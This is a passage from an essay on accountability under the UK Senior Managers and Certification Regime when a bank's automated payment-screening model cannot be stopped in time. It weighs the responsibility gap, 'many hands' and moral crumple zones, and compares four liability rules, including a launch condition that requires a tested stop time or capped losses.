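Tracing fails if the manager could not have foreseen the risk, but whether a risk was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. A description as specific as "this supplier will change this file tonight" is never foreseeable, while one as general as "something will go wrong" always is, so neither distinguishes careless managers from careful ones. A sensible test is whether a description available at the time would have suggested a precaution, as "inputs will sometimes go missing" does. A manager who knows that the stop is slow can less easily plead that a fault was unforeseeable, because a cap on volume limits the damage even from faults that nobody has thought of.

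On the first day, a manager who inherits a model has made no choice about it to which blame could be traced. After six months there may be one, because by then the manager has chosen whether to ask how long the model takes to stop and whether to leave it running.

Sometimes other people control the deployment, as when a parent company builds a model and requires its UK bank to use it. A UK manager who can still cap the payments that the bank's own software releases has some control. If the manager asked for a cap and the board refused, the board bears most of the blame. Resigning in protest would seldom have stopped the model.

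Blame is hardest to trace to an earlier decision when the risk builds up through many small ones. Ten teams might each have a good reason to connect one more process to the model's scores, until a fault that once would have delayed a few reviews can drain accounts. A reasonable person may find no single choice to criticise.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines leave nobody to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias started from the premise that blame requires control. He argued that an ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict its behaviour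 or fairly take the blame. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines and would have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

One of Matthias's examples concerns delay rather than learning. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias holds that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, and that society bears the cost. He later gives the example of machines that work too fast for a person to supervise, such as the controller for 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower.

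For a senior manager, the Mars case supports little more than the second premise of the objection. The technician did not decide to send a vehicle that nobody could steer in time. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts without proper warning of their dangers, but he calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. In a bank, the decision to deploy the system is the main point, and there is usually an alternative, such as a cap, a simpler model or a slower launch.

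Matthias's argument also depends on unpredictability. The bank may be unable to predict which payment its model will misjudge, but before the model makes any decisions, the bank can measure how long it takes to stop it. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will make no errors. A manager who has to keep total losses under a limit doesn't need that guarantee, because an error rate and a cap on volume are enough to estimate the losses.

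### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

A different worry is that many people are responsible but none of them stands out. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described this as the problem of "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability that she thought computers created. The other three were treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies all four to machine learning. It quotes her explanation that the most obvious cause of a mishap often lies far from where people made the decisions.

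The bank case fits this description, since the supplier, the model's builder and the manager who approved it each played a part. Machine learning involves even more people, because developers often build on models that other companies trained for general use.

Cooper and colleagues say that when many people contribute to a harm, most or all of them could in principle be accountable. The SMCR names managers in advance so that the regulator doesn't have to search every team and supplier for someone to hold accountable. A named manager must answer for the harm but may have done nothing wrong.

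Engineers who show that a tumour-detection system is 94% accurate may excuse each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%. Cooper and colleagues reply that people chose to accept that margin. Likewise, a manager who accepts a 2% error rate in payment screening has made a decision and should be able to defend it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the danger of blaming one person too easily when an automated system fails. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who had limited control over the system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

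Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but she points out that a pipe had been clogging for weeks and the plant's management had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

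At the bank, the night analyst is nearest the failure. Elish's account therefore partly supports the SMCR, which directs attention to the senior people who control budgets, staffing and design. But a senior manager can become a crumple zone too. A head of payments who is named as the model's owner, but has no off switch because they lost the argument for funding one, is in much the same position as the operators.

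Penalties so far don't suggest that managers are taking the blame for their firms. TSB's penalty for its failed IT migration was almost 600 times its chief information officer's. But after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber settled with the victim's family while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, according to Htin in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*.

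Htin, a lawyer who writes mainly about American law, argues that people who passively watch a reliable system stop paying attention, so a regulator that requires them to catch the system's rare failures is in effect requiring them to break the law. On that argument, it would be unfair to require a manager to personally halt a model within seconds, but not to require the manager to have a limit built into the software, because people can do that.

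### Control through design

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) offer a way to prevent the gap. They take the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons and set two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires a design that always lets someone trace an outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Designers must meet the tracing condition in advance, whereas the tracing reply assigns blame afterwards, but the reply is easier to apply when the system meets the condition.

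The screening model failed the tracking condition. The bank used it to stop fraud, yet it kept releasing payments when it had no payee details to check. A rule that held those payments would have made the system respond to the bank's reasons while everybody slept. This weakens the second premise of the objection. A manager can control a model during a fault through limits set months earlier, just as a person who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of the house while out at work.

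The tracing condition is easier to meet on paper. A responsibilities map connects every outcome to a named manager, but if that manager doesn't understand what the model can do, they can't explain the outcome. They would then be Elish's crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

### Blame, explanation and repair

People can still have several duties when they are not to blame for a harm. Cooper and colleagues separate three ideas that are often confused. Blame belongs to someone who caused or contributed to harm through a faulty action. Accountability, in a sense they take from the political scientist Mark Bovens, is an enforceable obligation to explain oneself to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and sometimes punish. Liability is an obligation to compensate. A company officer can be accountable because of their position, without being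 directly responsible for the harm.

A manager who took every reasonable precaution would not deserve blame if the model released thousands of bad payments anyway. The manager should still find out what happened, tell the regulators and customers, keep the model off until the weakness is fixed, and see that the bank pays compensation. These duties apply even if the manager could not have stopped the model in time, and a manager who refuses to carry them out can be blamed for refusing.

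Shabad (2026), in *The three-year test*, is less confident that managers can explain what they don't control. He argues that people can answer only for decisions they made themselves, so managers who delegate decisions to automated systems can describe what happened but can't answer for it. His test is whether a senior leader could defend a significant decision three years later, under hostile questioning and without documents. He is right that no manager could do this for individual payments. But the manager did decide to let the model release payments, and should be able to pass the test on that decision. Someone who inherited the model could at least explain why they kept it.

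A further argument is that managers consent to the risk, because they accept well-paid jobs knowing that regulators may hold them responsible for whatever happens in their area. That consent makes it fair to demand explanations from them, and perhaps to remove them from a role they can't perform. It does less to justify a public finding of misconduct, which would be false if the manager did nothing wrong, whatever risk they accepted.

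### Four possible rules

Parliament could choose among several rules for a model that cannot be stopped in time. The table shows how four of them would apply to two managers, assuming in each case that the firm has broken a regulatory requirement or would break one by launching the model.

| Rule | A manager who timed the stop, found it too slow and recorded good reasons for not imposing a cap | A manager who never asked how long a stop would take |
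|---|---|---|
| Present fault test | Probably not liable | Liable if the regulator proves that a competent manager would have acted differently |
| Reversed burden of proof | Probably not liable, but has to prove it | Liable unless they can prove that they took reasonable steps |
| Liability for the firm alone | No penalty | No penalty |
| No launch without a timely stop or capped losses | Has to impose a cap or speed up the stop before launch | Has to measure the stop before launch, and is clearly at fault if the model runs anyway |

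**The present test** is the closest of the four to what the tracing reply supports, because it excuses someone who could not have known or acted. Its main weakness is vagueness. Htin warns that when nobody can explain why a model failed, courts may assume that someone must have omitted a precaution simply because an accident happened.

A formula from American negligence law can help here, although the UK test does not use it. A party is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose the rule that holds payments with missing data costs £5,000 a year, and without it the bank has a 10% annual chance of losing £500,000. The expected loss is £50,000 a year, so leaving out the rule is negligent. In the earlier example, the permanent cap of 1,500 decisions an hour reduced the loss from one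 fault by £30,000. At a 10% annual chance, that is worth £3,000 a year, far less than the wages of staff to check up to 500 extra payments an hour, so leaving out the cap is not negligent under the formula.

Htin objects that B has no clear value for AI, because people may be unable to check the output of a model that detects patterns they can't see. That objection applies to checking the model's reasoning, but the bank can price a cap or a missing-data rule without understanding the model.

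**The reversed burden of proof** was part of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. Once a regulator had shown that a bank had broken a rule in a senior manager's area, the manager would have been guilty of misconduct unless they satisfied the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. In October 2015, before the regime started, the government announced that it would extend the regime to all authorised firms and drop the reversed burden, which it considered disproportionate for so many smaller businesses. Some lawyers had also questioned whether the provision was compatible with the presumption of innocence. Parliament replaced it in May 2016, and it never took effect.

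The change matters most when evidence is missing. If nobody can show whether a manager asked about the stop time, the regulator loses under the present test, whereas the manager would have lost under the old one. The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that managers can make sure evidence exists, while a regulator arrives years later. Reversing it would also mean that managers no longer benefit from avoiding awkward questions. Htin proposes a similar rule for companies that develop AI, which would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they had followed a recognised standard. But he is writing about compensation claims, and the case for reversing the burden is weaker when an individual could lose their career.

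A reversed burden would be especially hard on managers who had left the firm and could no longer search its records. If four managers shared responsibility for a model, each would have to clear themselves and might commission a separate file to do so. A bank with 50 important models could end up with 200 files. Some of those records would be useful, such as the results of a timed shutdown, but others would only show that a meeting took place. Shabad argues that a complete audit trail can still leave unclear who understood the system and took responsibility for it. But his main example also shows that records matter. Denmark's regulator found that Danske Bank had documented its decisions so poorly that its boards could not answer questions about them.

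The rule might also discourage managers from approving useful models. The benefits of a good model go mostly to customers and shareholders, while the manager who approves it would carry the personal risk. Because nobody investigates a manager for failing to modernise, a cautious one could leave customers with a slow manual process that makes more mistakes.

**Liability for the firm alone** would remove that fear. The firm earns the profit, pays for the controls and can compensate customers, which few individuals could do. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability, liability without proof of fault, for those best placed to prevent a harm. It would shift the cost of bad luck away from the victims, and nobody would have to pick one culprit from the many people involved. Htin fears that strict liability would act as a tax on innovation and thinks it is poorly suited to products that change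 after sale.

The main objection to fining the firm is that shareholders would pay, while the executive who took the risk might already have left with a bonus. Whether that matters depends on how far personal accountability changes managers' behaviour, and evidence on this is limited. About 95% of the firms surveyed for a PRA evaluation published in 2020 said the SMCR had improved individual behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their supervisor that.

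Historical evidence provides a less direct but more rigorous test. In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws limited the liability of those who married after the change. Banks run by the protected bankers borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. This suggests that personal exposure restrains risk-taking. But bankers without this protection stood to lose family wealth if their bank failed, a much stronger incentive than a distant chance of a fine.

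Fines under the SMCR are rare and fairly small. TSB's former chief information officer, for example, paid about five and a half weeks' income. If the regime deters managers, it is probably because they fear a long investigation, a lost approval or a ruined reputation. These risks can worry careful managers as much as careless ones, so a clearer standard might improve deterrence more than heavier penalties would.

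A launch condition would provide such a standard. No model could run unless the firm had tested its stop time and found it shorter than the harm window, or had capped the possible losses. The bank in the example would fail now but pass with faster detection or the permanent cap.

This rule applies when the manager has the most control, so it largely avoids the objection about control. It doesn't require anyone to stay alert through the night. After a fault, the regulator could ask whether the test took place and what it found, which is easier to settle than what a competent manager would have thought of. A manager who inherited a model would also receive its test result, and one whose parent company wanted to launch too early would have a legal reason to refuse.

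The condition would be easy to game. The bank could pass by raising its loss limit from £100,000 to £120,000, without stopping the model any faster. It could also test only an obvious fault that staff catch at once. On the earlier figures, a small fault that went unnoticed for a month would still cost it over £1 million. Regulators would have to review the limits and choose some of the faults to be tested, including subtle ones. But no drill can measure how long staff will take to notice a fault that nobody has imagined.

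The condition would sometimes be wasteful as well, since it might force the bank to adopt the cap even though, on the figures above, the cap costs more than it saves. The bank's expected loss is an incomplete measure because it omits larger faults and much of the harm to customers, but a strict rule would not allow for that debate. If the condition applied only to AI, firms might also go back to teams of staff whose mistakes take just as long to find. Applying it to any high-volume process, with exceptions that the firm has to justify in advance, would avoid the worst of these problems.

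Parliament could place the launch condition on the firm and keep the present fault standard for the manager. A manager who launched the model without the required test would have little defence. If the model passed an honest test and then developed a fault nobody had foreseen, the manager would still have to explain what happened and put it right, but would have a strong answer to a charge of misconduct.
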